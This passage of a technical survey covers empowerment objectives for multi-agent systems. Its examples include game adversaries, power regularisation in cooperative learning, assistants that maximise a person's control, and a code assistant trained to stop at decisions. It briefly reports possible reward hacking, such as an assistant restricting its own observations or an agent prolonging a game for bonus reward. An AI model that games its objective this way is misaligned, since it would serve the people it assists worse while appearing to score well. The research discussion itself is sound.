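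With no second horizon ($m = 0$), which they treat as ordinary empowerment, the player did not try to avoid the ghosts, and lengthening the first horizon, $n$, made no difference. With a second horizon of even one step, the player fled when ghosts came within its horizon and survived longer. Its survival time rose again with each increase in $m$. When there was a second horizon, a longer first horizon generally helped too, although $n = 2$ did better than the trend, apparently because of the maze's layout around one starting position. From one starting position they examined in detail, the player needed a combined horizon of three or four steps to survive, and the gains levelled off at larger values of $n$.

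The failure at $m = 0$ has the same cause as the high empowerment next to a motionless hunter. The program picked the sequence that contributed most to the player's present empowerment, and a sequence that ended in death could contribute as much as one that ended in safety. The usual rule scores the state after each action, so it already partly accounts for what the player can do next. The experiment is therefore evidence against this program's way of choosing moves, but not against every use of empowerment with a single horizon.

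The player also often moved back and forth between two cells until a nearby ghost was directly behind it, then kept the ghost there. It did not do this when other ghosts were close enough to surround it. A ghost directly behind the player was completely predictable, which made the player's own future easier to control. Anthony and colleagues add that the player could also die whenever it chose, which gave it one more outcome it could bring about.

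Someone playing for survival would probably keep further from the ghosts. Staying close worked because the program had the ghosts' algorithm, which never changed. Anthony and colleagues expect better opponent models to produce better play, but they did not test the player with a wrong model. Without a model, they suggest assuming that the other agents greedily maximise their own empowerment over a short horizon. That assumption would have been a poor fit for these ghosts, which moved towards the player even when this took them into dead ends.

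### Other agents as interference

Two agents can reduce each other's control just by sharing a space. Capdepuy and colleagues calculated this effect for two agents on a line of tiles. Each chooses to move left, move right or stay, and both act at once. They can't occupy the same tile, and if both try to enter the same empty tile, one of them, chosen at random, gets it. The table gives the total information that both agents' actions send to the next state, first when the agents choose independently and then when they can coordinate.

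| Starting position | Independent choices | Coordinated choices |
|---|---|---|
| Next to each other | 2.50 bits | 2.58 bits |
| One empty tile between them | 2.92 bits | 3.00 bits |
| Two empty tiles between them | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

At two tiles apart the agents can't collide, so all nine combinations of moves give different results. When the agents are closer together, coordination recovers only a little of the lost control. If the agents can't stay still, the total is 2 bits at every distance and coordination adds nothing, so a small change in the available actions determines whether the agents gain from cooperating. In a search of about 1.5 million simple two-agent channels, Capdepuy and colleagues found none where coordination more than doubled the total. They expect agents that maximise empowerment to start coordinating or to move apart, but these calculations cover only a single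 step and don't simulate such agents.

Shah and colleagues developed a method for continuous systems with many agents. It treats them as users of an interference channel, like several pairs of people talking in one room. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own future state, and everyone else's actions are noise. The method extends single-agent water-filling:

1. Work out how strongly each agent's pushes affect its own future state and everyone else's.
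2. Give each agent a starting set of probing actions within its power budget.
3. Take one agent, add the effects of all the others' probing actions to its sensor noise, and repeat its water-filling with the new noise.
4. Do the same for each agent in turn until the results stop changing.

Suppose there are two agents, each with a single channel. Let $g_{11}$ be the squared gain from the first agent's pushes to its own state, and $g_{12}$ the squared gain from the second agent's pushes to the first agent's state. With sensor noise of variance 1, the first agent's empowerment is

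$$\mathfrak{E}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{g_{11} P_1}{1 + g_{12} P_2}\right).$$

With $g_{11} = 4$ and $P_1 = 2$, the first agent has 1.58 bits when it is alone. A second agent with $P_2 = 2$ and $g_{12} = 1$ reduces this to 0.94 bits.

If the process settles, the result is a Nash equilibrium, as *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* (2025) explains. The standard form of this game always has at least one equilibrium, but *Asynchronous Iterative Waterfilling for Gaussian Frequency-Selective Interference Channels* (2008) notes that it may have several, depending on the interference.

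For example, let two agents share two channels. Each has a power of 1, a squared gain of 1 to its own state and a squared gain of 2 to the other agent's state. If each uses a different channel, both have 0.5 bits and neither has a reason to change. If both divide their power equally between the channels, neither has a reason to change, but each has only 0.32 bits. If both start in the same channel and update at the same moment, they keep switching channels together and never settle. Updating in turn solves this problem, because once the first agent has left, the second stays where it is. But even a unique equilibrium doesn't ensure stable updates, according to *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* (2009). Shah and colleagues update the agents in turn and rely on a proof that the process reaches a single equilibrium under conditions that rule out cases like this one.

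An equilibrium also differs from a worst case because each agent tries to increase its own control, not to reduce anyone else's. If the second agent in the example became adversarial, it would move its power into the channel the first agent was using and cut the first agent's control from 0.5 bits to 0.21. With Gaussian probing actions, the first agent could guarantee itself at most 0.32 bits, by dividing its power equally.

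The method uses a second opponent model for choosing moves, in which each agent assumes that nobody else pushes at that step and picks the action that leads to its own highest empowerment. The interference in the score comes from actions the others could take, not from what they will do, so a strong neighbour that never moves still lowers an agent's calculated empowerment.

### Linked pendulums and a flock

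Shah and colleagues first tried the method on two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent applied torque to its own hinge, sensed its own angle and looked 1.3 seconds ahead. The researchers varied the maximum torque of both agents.

When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker agent down. When the two had similar strength, both could rise together, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. Neither pendulum reached the top with a maximum torque below about 0.5. The stronger agent's score depended only on its own angle, so it took control from the weaker agent as a side effect of keeping its own.

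When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand pendulum reached the top over a much wider range of torques, including some at which it could not reach the top when each agent maximised its own empowerment.

The second test simulated a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed. In the standard model, each agent turns towards the average direction of its neighbours, and soon the whole flock flies the same way. Shah and colleagues let each agent also control how fast it turned, with its own heading as its sensor.

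In the standard flock, average empowerment fell as the agents lined up, because each agent's neighbours increasingly determined its heading. When the agents maximised their own empowerment, the average stayed much higher and the flock never settled on a common direction. Starting from random headings, the agents formed thin strands and then a single band in which two streams flew in opposite directions. Alignment, measured as 1 when all agents fly the same way, stayed near 0. The higher average is unsurprising, since the standard flock wasn't maximising anything. The two streams are more interesting, because the objective doesn't specify groups or opposite directions.

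In another run with 100 agents, all but one maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader flew against the rest of the flock, who aligned with one another.

The opposing streams depend on what the agents sense. In an earlier model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, each agent tried to keep open as many different future views of its neighbours as it could. Those agents stayed together and flew in the same direction. Shah and colleagues attribute at least part of this difference to the sensor, because the agents in the earlier model responded to what they could see around them, while those in the divided flock measured only control over their own heading.

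## Objectives that limit what other agents can control

In the linked pendulums, a strong agent held a weaker one down as a side effect of keeping its own control. A designer can also make this the aim by giving the other agent's empowerment a negative weight in the objective. Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Julian Togelius did this in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* to produce video game opponents that would adapt to new levels and abilities without new rules. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton had introduced the general method two years earlier in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, where they used it for friendly characters by giving the player's empowerment a positive weight.

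### Coupled empowerment

The computer-controlled character, here called the adversary, chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of three quantities:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\Big(\alpha_A\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}^A_n(s_{t+2})\big] + \alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}^P_n(s_{t+1})\big] + \alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}^T_n(s_{t+2})\big]\Big).$$

$\mathfrak{E}^A_n$ is the adversary's own empowerment and $\mathfrak{E}^P_n$ is the player's, which has a negative weight. $\mathfrak{E}^T_n$ is transfer empowerment, the channel capacity from the adversary's next $n$ actions to what the player's sensor later registers. Even when the adversary can't yet lower the player's control, this term makes it prefer places from which it can affect what the player senses, and so may be able to lower the player's control later.

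The adversary and the player take turns, so the calculation has two stages:

1. For each of its actions, the adversary works out which states may follow. The player moves next from these states, so this is where the adversary calculates the player's empowerment.
2. The adversary then considers every reply the player could make and treats them all as equally likely. It calculates its own empowerment and the transfer empowerment in the states that result.

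This opponent model is crude because it makes the player as likely to walk into a fire as away from one. The three researchers suggest assuming instead that the player maximises its own empowerment. They advise against assuming that the player tries to minimise the adversary's empowerment, because people often avoid enemies when fighting doesn't help win the game.

A wounded character in a game can usually move as well as a healthy one, so an adversary that looks only a few steps ahead would gain nothing by wounding the player. The adversary's model of the game was therefore changed so that a character's action succeeds with probability $h/h_{\max}$, the fraction of its health remaining, and otherwise does nothing. A healthy agent at the centre of the three-by-three room has 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment. With two of its four health points it would have 1 bit, with one point 0.5 bits,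 and with none 0 bits. The change is unnecessary if the horizon is long enough, because the calculation then includes the player's death.

### Three dungeons

In these experiments, the player has to reach a goal tile. Each character senses its own position, orientation and health. It also senses the identity and relative position of other characters within three tiles, unless a wall is in the way, but not their health. By default, the adversary looks three steps ahead and uses weights of 0.5 for its own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer empowerment.

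The first dungeon was an arena divided in two by a wall with a narrow gap at each end. The adversary could shoot. With the standard weights, it stayed in its own half, where it had room to move, and killed the player with two shots if the player came in. When the weight on the player's empowerment was doubled to −1 and the weight on the adversary's own empowerment was almost removed, the adversary went through the gap and chased the player. When the player could shoot too, the adversary dodged and kept its distance.

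In the second dungeon, the two characters stood on a platform surrounded by lava, which took one of their four health points per step. An adversary that could only move went up to the player and blocked its way. When the adversary could also push, with the same objective and weights, it pushed the player into the lava and then blocked every route back to the platform.

When the adversary could fly and shoot, its behaviour changed again. It escaped over the lava from a player who could only fight at close range, and came back to shoot when the player turned away. When the researchers put a healing tile in the middle of the platform, a badly wounded adversary took the tile, pushing the player off it if necessary.

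The third dungeon tested harm at a distance. The player walked along a corridor past three turrets, while the adversary stood behind a wall next to the triggers that fired them. The adversary's own empowerment gave it no reason to prefer one trigger to another, because its sensor didn't register the player's health. Transfer empowerment gave it a reason, because an arrow changes what the player senses. The adversary fired the correct turrets and waited between the triggers when the player was between turrets. As the player approached the opening in the wall, the adversary left the triggers and attacked directly. With only one of its two health points left, the adversary stayed where it was and shot.

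These experiments show what the objective can produce, but not how often or how well it works. In this qualitative study, the researchers picked the combinations of abilities and surroundings that gave the largest differences in behaviour, described what happened and published videos. They reported no win rates and tested no human players. They also say that adversaries that search for a win behave bluntly by comparison, but they did not run one in the same dungeons.

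### Why the adversary healed the player

In one version of the experiment, the adversary on the platform could also heal the player by one point. It still pushed the player into the lava, but when the player was close to death, the adversary healed it. This kept the player's health just high enough for it to survive, but too low for it to get back to the platform.

A dead player has no empowerment, so the negative weight on the player's empowerment would, by itself, favour letting the player die. But the adversary can push a living player around and sense the result, which adds to its own empowerment. Suppose the adversary has 3 bits of empowerment when the player is dead and 4 bits when the player is alive but helpless, and that the helpless player has 0.5 bits and transfer empowerment is 1 bit. With the standard weights, letting the player die scores $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, and keeping it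 alive but helpless scores $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.85$. If the weight on the adversary's own empowerment falls to 0.1, the scores become 0.3 for letting the player die and 0.25 for keeping it alive. In the experiment, the adversary also let the player die when this weight was reduced.

Belikov suggests that other agents may keep an empowerment maximiser from getting stuck on a controllable object, such as the screen with 256 pictures, by disturbing the object or competing for it. In the lava case, the controllable object was the player, which was too weak to disturb anything.

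A reward for defeating the player would not lead to this behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.9, a defeat that earns 1 point now is worth at most 0.9 if the adversary heals the player and waits another step, and the player might escape in the meantime. If the adversary were instead rewarded for keeping the player from the goal tile, it would receive the same reward whether the player was helpless or dead. It could then heal the player but would gain nothing by doing so, whereas under coupled empowerment it does gain from healing.

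Lowering a player's control can also help the player to win. The researchers expect their method to suit games in which progress brings more options, and they think most games are like this. But in the fork example, the player's two-step empowerment is 0 bits on the goal tile and up to 3.17 bits in the room. An adversary that minimised it would push the player onto the goal tile and so give the player the only point in the game.

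### Limiting the damage another agent can do

An agent can protect itself from others without trying to reduce their options. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) considers teams that share a reward. Such teams are often most efficient when they work as an assembly line, but then a single agent that breaks down or turns hostile can ruin everyone's work. The paper's objective penalises this dependence on single agents.

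They define the power of agent $j$ over agent $i$ as the most that $j$ could lower $i$'s expected return by changing one action:

$$\text{power}(i,j \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_i + U_i(s')\big] - \min_{a_j}\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_i + U_i(s') \mid a_j\big].$$

In the first term every agent follows its usual policy, and in the second $j$ takes the action that is worst for $i$. $U_i(s')$ is $i$'s expected return from the next state, where every agent follows its usual policy again. Unlike empowerment, power here is measured in reward, and it counts only influence that could lower $i$'s return. It is relative to $j$'s usual policy, so if every action open to $j$ lowers $i$'s return by the same ten points, $j$ has no power over $i$. The agent maximises its ordinary return minus $\lambda$ times the power that others have over it, summed over the states it passes through. When there are several other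 agents, Li and Dennis average those agents' power.

The simplest example is a game in which the agent and its partner each move once, at the same time. An agent that plays X gets 3 points if its partner cooperates and 0 if the partner attacks. An agent that plays Y gets 2 points whatever the partner does. The partner has a power of 3 over an agent that plays X and none over one that plays Y, so X is worth $3 - 3\lambda$ and Y is worth 2. The agent switches to Y when $\lambda$ exceeds one third.

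The penalty has to apply in every state, including those reached only after something has gone wrong. If it applied only at the start, agents that had cautiously worked alone would trust each other more after one of them failed and would form an assembly line, because the calculation allows for only one bad action.

Li and Dennis prove that a set of policies always exists in which every agent best balances reward and power, given what the others do. Nash's theorem on equilibria doesn't apply directly, because an agent's payoff depends on the policies as well as the actions taken. Their proof replaces the penalty with a second game, in which an adversary sometimes takes over one agent's move at random. If the partner in the example turns hostile with probability $\lambda$, then X earns $3(1-\lambda)$ on average, which equals $3 - 3\lambda$. The second game has an ordinary equilibrium, which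 they find by working backwards from the last step. The result covers games with finitely many states, actions and steps, and weights between 0 and 1, since the proof treats $\lambda$ as a probability.

The proof also suggests training agents by replacing a partner's action with a hostile one in a randomly chosen fraction $\lambda$ of steps. A second method subtracts the penalty from the reward at every step, which requires a simulator that can go back and try the hostile action. Li and Dennis compared the two methods in a version of *Overcooked*, a game about making soup. One agent had onions, the other had tomatoes, and a soup with both was worthless. Each had a distant pot of its own, and they shared a closer one. The pair could make nine soups if one agent used the shared pot, or eight if both used their own pots, where neither could spoil the other's soup. In a second version, mixing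 the ingredients caused an explosion that took 100,000 points off the score.

| Kitchen and training method | Reward | Power over first agent | Power over second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary, random hostile actions | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Ordinary, penalty at every step | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive, reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosive, random hostile actions | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
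| Explosive, penalty at every step | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

(These are averages over five training runs. Power adds up over a whole game, so it can exceed the reward.)

In the ordinary kitchen, the penalty reduced the agents' reward by a tenth and their power over each other by about 60 per cent. In the explosive kitchen, $\lambda$ was 0.0001, so hostile actions occurred in only one training step in 10,000, and agents trained that way usually didn't learn to avoid the danger. The penalty worked because it subtracted about 10 points at every step for the possible explosion.

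Low power does not show that a policy is good, because others have no power over an agent with no reward to lose. One variant in the ordinary kitchen trained too slowly to learn the task, and ended with a reward of 0 and a power of 0. The tests also covered only agents with a shared reward. The definition allows a hostile agent only one action, but the adversary in the lava dungeon needed several to push the player in and then block its way back.

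### Rewarding agents for responding to each other

Agents that train together can also fail by learning to expect particular actions from their partners instead of watching what they do. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) adds a measure of influence, called social empowerment, to the shared reward to discourage this. The measure has two versions.

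Their form of transfer empowerment runs from one agent's action to another agent's next action:

$$\mathfrak{E}^{k \to j}(s_t) = \max_{p(a^k_t)} I(A^k_t; A^j_{t+1} \mid s_t).$$

In the dungeons, transfer empowerment ended at the player's sensor, so an arrow counted whether or not the player reacted. In this version, the influence must pass through the second agent's policy, so the value is high only if that agent responds reliably. Calculating it for every pair of agents takes a lot of computation in large groups. The other version, joint empowerment, is the channel capacity from all the agents' combined actions to the next state.

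They compared these bonuses with MADDPG, a standard method for training agents together. In one task, a speaker that can't move sends symbols to guide a listener to a landmark. In another, three agents must each reach a different landmark. In a third, three cars share a road. The first three rows of the table use transfer empowerment and the others use joint empowerment.

| Task and measure | Standard training | With empowerment |
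|---|---|---|
| Listener, three landmarks: reached target | 92.0% | 91.1% |
| Listener, six landmarks and obstacles: reached target | 40.5% | 61.1% |
| Listener, six landmarks and obstacles: hit an obstacle | 49.4% | 31.1% |
| Three agents, three landmarks: succeeded | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Three agents, three landmarks: collided | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| Three cars at junctions: collided | 12.7% | 5.6% |

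The bonus helped most in the harder tasks. A speaker with three symbols for three landmarks can use a fixed code without reacting to anything, but one with only five symbols for six landmarks does better to steer the listener as it moves. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern with shorter training, but this time the bonus did harm in the easy task. With the bonus, the listener's average distance from its target was 0.41, compared with 0.22 under standard training. In the hardest task, the bonus reduced that distance from 0.52 to 0.44 and the rate of hitting obstacles from 60 to 27 per cent.

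The experiments also included a bonus for the influence that agents actually exert, which corresponds to effective empowerment. In all three tasks, this bonus left the listener further from the target than standard training did. It again favours varied actions over the best one, whereas transfer empowerment depends on how the partner would respond if the agent acted differently.

These results don't show that the agents can cope with unfamiliar partners, because all of them come from agents that had trained together. The 2020 paper gives such partners as a reason for the work but leaves them to future research, and the 2022 paper states that they are not its aim. The fall in collisions may also have little to do with responsiveness. Joint empowerment is low wherever agents are too close together to manoeuvre, and that alone is enough to keep them apart.

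Responsiveness also makes an agent easier to exploit. After training with transfer empowerment, the speaker had almost perfect control over the listener's movements. This is useful when the speaker is honest, but a hostile speaker could steer the same listener into an obstacle. Power regularisation would penalise the listener for depending on the messages, while transfer empowerment rewards it for following them. Neither objective determines how far an agent should trust its partners, so the designer has to decide.

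### Compared with a zero-sum reward

Suppose a player stands in a hall with four doors, one of which leads to a treasure worth 1 point. The player can stay or go through any door, so it has $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits of one-step empowerment. An adversary with one lock and a zero-sum reward locks the treasure door. If the adversary instead minimises the player's empowerment, locking any door reduces it to 2 bits, so an adversary that chooses at random locks the treasure door only a quarter of the time.

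With four locks, the first adversary still needs only one and has no reason to lock the other doors. The second adversary locks all four doors, which leaves the player with 0 bits.

The second adversary doesn't need information about the player's goal. This is the main advantage of a controllability objective, and it is useful when the goal is unknown or the designer keeps changing the game. The objective also gives the adversary something to work towards when a win is too many steps away for it to plan. Even when planning only three steps ahead, the adversary in the dungeon found uses for pushing, turrets and healing that nobody had written into a reward. A program that searched far enough ahead for a win might also have found the uses for pushing and turrets.

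An adversary with this kind of objective takes away options that have nothing to do with the contest, and may continue after the contest is effectively over. A zero-sum reward limits the damage to whatever affects the score. Protective objectives can cause the same harm if restraining others is the easiest way to protect the agent. In Li and Dennis's game, the safe move Y could represent either working alone or locking the partner up, and the agent's calculation would be the same. The shared reward in their kitchen tasks discouraged locking the partner up, because the partner then couldn't make soup.

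If coupled empowerment is added to a reward for winning, an agent can score more by prolonging the game than by winning it, as with any bonus it can keep collecting. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and ends the game, and the discount factor is 0.9. Keeping the player captive, which adds 1.85 to the coupled score per step, is then worth more than winning unless the weight on that score is below about 0.054.

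## Maximising a person's control instead of inferring their reward

An assistant can help a person without knowing their goal if its designer gives the person's control a positive weight in its objective. For example, it can unlock every door in a hall without knowing which one leads to the treasure. An adversary doesn't need to know this either, since it can hinder the person by locking every door.

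The usual alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the assistant infers a reward function from the person's behaviour and then tries to maximise it. Myers, Ellis and colleagues explain in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that this is difficult because people make mistakes in pursuing their goals, may not know what their goals are, and change their minds. An assistant that competently pursues a slightly wrong reward function may do harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) calls the appeal of maximising a person's control intuitive, because the assistant should help them reach as many states as possible, whichever they turn out to want.

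How well this works depends on how much the assistant can do. Suppose all four doors in the hall are locked. If the assistant has time to open all of them, the person's one-step empowerment rises from 0 to 2.32 bits, and the person can reach the treasure whichever door it is behind. If the assistant can open only one, every door adds 1 bit, so the assistant chooses at random and opens the right door a quarter of the time. An assistant that guessed the person's goal correctly half the time would do better.

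### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Myers and colleagues train the assistant to maximise the person's effective empowerment, the control they exert under the policy they actually follow, summed over time:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(A^H_t; S^+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

$A^H_t$ is the person's action at step $t$, and $S^+$ is the state at a random later step, which is ten steps ahead on average if $\gamma$ is 0.9. A greedy version limited to the present step did far worse.

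The mutual information is hard to calculate when a state is, say, an image of a kitchen, because no program can list all the images that might follow. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues had proposed an earlier method in *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment". It simulates random sequences of actions and measures how widely the final states vary. This works in small worlds but becomes impractical in complicated ones. Myers and colleagues use recorded experience instead:

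1. Let the person and the assistant act, and record each state, both actions and a state that followed some time later.
2. Set up three neural networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers. The first, $\phi$, takes the state and both actions. The second, $\phi'$, takes the state and the assistant's action but not the person's. The third, $\psi$, takes a future state.
3. Mix up the future states from many records, and train the networks to match each one to the record it came from. A good match is one where the two lists of numbers have a large inner product.
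4. Give the assistant the reward $(\phi - \phi')^{\top}\psi$, and improve its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.
5. Collect new experience with the improved policy and repeat.

Step 3 is called contrastive learning, and the lists of numbers are contrastive successor features, because they encode which states tend to follow. After enough training, $\phi^{\top}\psi$ measures how much more likely a future state is after this state and these two actions than it is in general. The product $\phi'^{\top}\psi$ measures the same thing without the person's action. Subtracting one from the other leaves, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the best policy,

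$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)},$$

where $a^R$ is the assistant's action and $a^H$ the person's. The average of this logarithm is the mutual information between the person's action and the future.

The lamp, for example, shows the pressed button's assigned colour nine times in ten. If the person presses each button half the time, each colour has a probability of 0.5 when the button is unknown. The reward is $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ when the assigned colour appears and $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ when the other colour does. The average reward is 0.53 bits, which matches the direct calculation.

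### A guaranteed minimum reward

More control is useful to a person only if it helps them get what they want. Myers and colleagues prove a connection under three main assumptions. The person chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is an action's expected return and $\beta$ measures how strongly returns affect the choice. All patterns of reward over the states are equally likely. And every state remains reachable in the long run. Then, for a discount factor close enough to 1,

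$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}},$$

where $J$ is the person's average return on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the objective above, calculated with natural logarithms. The reasoning is that such a person acts at random unless some actions are worth more than others. If their actions carry a lot of information about the future, something must be at stake, and they must be getting some of it. With $\beta = 5$, an $\mathcal{E}$ of 0.04 guarantees an average return of 0.11, and an $\mathcal{E}$ of 0.16 guarantees 0.22.

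This result is limited because the assistant could raise the guaranteed minimum while the actual return, which may be far above it, falls. The result also depends heavily on the second assumption, as the theorems about power-seeking did on a similar one, but real people care about some states much more than others. In an example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot gave someone 9 bits of control over irrelevant switches while blocking every room they wanted to enter.

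### An obstacle grid and a kitchen

The first test used a grid from the earlier work on *AvE*, in which a simulated person tries to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and the assistant can push the obstacles one tile at a time. With two obstacles, *AvE* and the new method eventually performed about equally well, though the new method learned more slowly. Myers and colleagues then tried five, seven and ten obstacles. The new method earned much more reward in these harder versions, where *AvE* did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Two methods that inferred the person's goal or reward also failed on all but the easiest grid.

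The second test used *Overcooked*, the soup-making game, with images as input. A program trained to imitate human players played the person's role. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Successor features | Inferred reward | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
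| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens, but the other methods were weak. The random assistant beat *AvE* in every kitchen and did at least as well as the reward-inferring assistant in two. The new method did 21 to 40 per cent better than the random assistant. The experiment had no assistant trained on the game's actual score, so it is unclear how much reward was lost by leaving the score out.

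In one episode in the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the simulated person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. An assistant rewarded for soups might have filled the other pot first. This one had learned to follow the person's lead because its objective rewarded making the person's actions matter more.

The method also has practical limits. The assistant has to observe the person's actions, and it learns by trial and error while working with them, which could be unpleasant for a real person. The method also assumes that both see the same state. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant might hack its reward by restricting its own observations, if it is able to, much like an agent that tampers with its sensor.

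### Protecting a leader in a game of tag

Nobody in those kitchens was trying to stop the person. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques included hostile agents in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021). They trained helpers to increase the choices open to another agent, the leader, without information about the leader's goal. They measured choice in three ways:

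- the number of states the leader can reach within a certain number of steps;
- the entropy of the leader's state after that many steps;
- the entropy of the leader's next action, which they call immediate choice.

The first measure is a form of mobility. Immediate choice is the easiest to calculate and doesn't require a list of states, so it also works where positions are continuous. But, like path occupancy, it gives credit for pressing useless buttons at random.

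In the tag game, pursuers earn a reward for catching the leader, and the leader loses reward when caught. The helpers learned to shield the leader by intercepting the pursuers, although their objective included no penalty for the leader being caught. This is probably because a leader with pursuers closing in has only a few sensible moves, and a helper that blocks the pursuers gives it more.

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared these helpers with others that received the leader's own reward. The pursuers caught the leader less often when its helpers had learned to maximise its choices, likely because these helpers got more feedback during training. Captures are occasional, so a helper rewarded for preventing them gets little feedback, while the leader's choices change whenever a pursuer comes closer. The advantage can't come from choice being a better description of the leader's goal, since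 a helper that perfectly maximised the leader's reward would, by definition, do at least as well on that reward.

A designer could get equally frequent feedback from an explicit reward, for instance by rewarding the helpers according to the distance between the leader and the nearest pursuer. That would probably narrow the gap, but the designer would have to know that pursuers are the danger, which the choice objective doesn't require.

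This is the main test so far of such an objective with adversarial agents present, but the pursuers learned to chase the leader before the helpers joined the game. A pursuer trained against the finished helpers, as the opponent that beat KataGo was trained against KataGo, might find a way to lure them out of position. The experiment doesn't test how the helpers would cope.

The same approach also failed without an opponent. In a grid world, helpers opened doors for the leader, as intended. But a helper with a short horizon blocked the leader from entering a tunnel with a large reward at the far end, because the leader could reach fewer states from inside it. With a longer horizon, the helper got out of the way. The short-horizon helper imposed on the leader the same choice that an agent maximising its own empowerment makes for itself in the fork example, where it gives up the point.

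### Writing only the predictable part

Programmers who use AI assistants often complain that a suggestion starts well but then makes a decision they didn't want, which they have to find and fix. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues train a language model to write the predictable part of the code and stop when a decision comes up.

Their training data consist of finished programs. They cut each program at a random point and use the untrained version of the assistant to estimate how likely the real continuation is. If $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), the assistant learns to write the next $i^*$ tokens and then stop:

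$$i^* = \max\left\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\right\}.$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the estimated probability of the whole continuation up to that length. The rule picks the longest continuation whose probability is above $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The continuation's probability is then 0.95 after one token, 0.86 after two, 0.77 after three and 0.23 after four. With $\eta = 0.32$ the threshold is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write two tokens. With $\eta = 4$ the threshold is 0.06, so it learns to write all four and perhaps more.

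The entropy of a person's next token limits how much empowerment they get from typing it, because the token can't share more information with the later text than its own entropy. If the token is easy to predict, typing it gives the person little control, and the assistant may as well do it for them. Ellis and colleagues estimate this entropy roughly from how improbable the text that was actually written is.

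Because entropy is only an upper limit, a token can be hard to predict without mattering. For example, the assistant will leave a variable's name to the programmer along with the real decisions. The opposite error, suggesting a predictable token that does matter, is more serious. If nearly everyone follows one command with another that deletes some files, the assistant will suggest the second command because it is predictable. Effective empowerment gives little weight to the rarely used option of keeping the files.

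Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with a second language model simulating the programmer, which could accept or reject each suggestion before adding its own code. On 554 competition problems, the simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192 per cent higher with assistants trained this way than with assistants trained on the same programs but with a different rule for suggestion length.

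They then compared two assistants in a study with 18 people. One assistant was trained to stop at decisions. The other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was in use.

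| | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

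The 78 per cent is 14 of the 18 participants. If people had no real preference, the probability of at least 14 choosing this assistant would be 0.015, which is the p-value Ellis and colleagues report. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

The trained assistant's acceptance rate was 31 per cent higher in relative terms, but participants still rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. Because the trained assistant made fewer suggestions, people accepted about 17 of them on average, compared with about 21 from the other. So participants preferred the assistant that interrupted less and needed less correction, although it didn't contribute more code. Ellis and colleagues suggest in the 2026 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that people like an assistant that does the easy tasks and leaves them the interesting work. That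 may be right, but people may also just prefer short suggestions, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The study used $\eta = 4$ because people in a pilot study liked that setting. This allows continuations with a probability as low as 1 in 16, so the assistant could learn to write past a decision that was still fairly open.

### Whether people mainly want empowerment

All these assistants help with a narrow task for a few minutes. In 2022 Jacob Cannell, an entrepreneur who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued that human empowerment could be almost the entire objective of an AI system far more capable than people. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

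- Whatever people want in the distant future, it helps them to become healthier, richer, better informed and more influential first. Over a long enough period, the plan that most empowers someone is therefore close to the plan that best serves their values.
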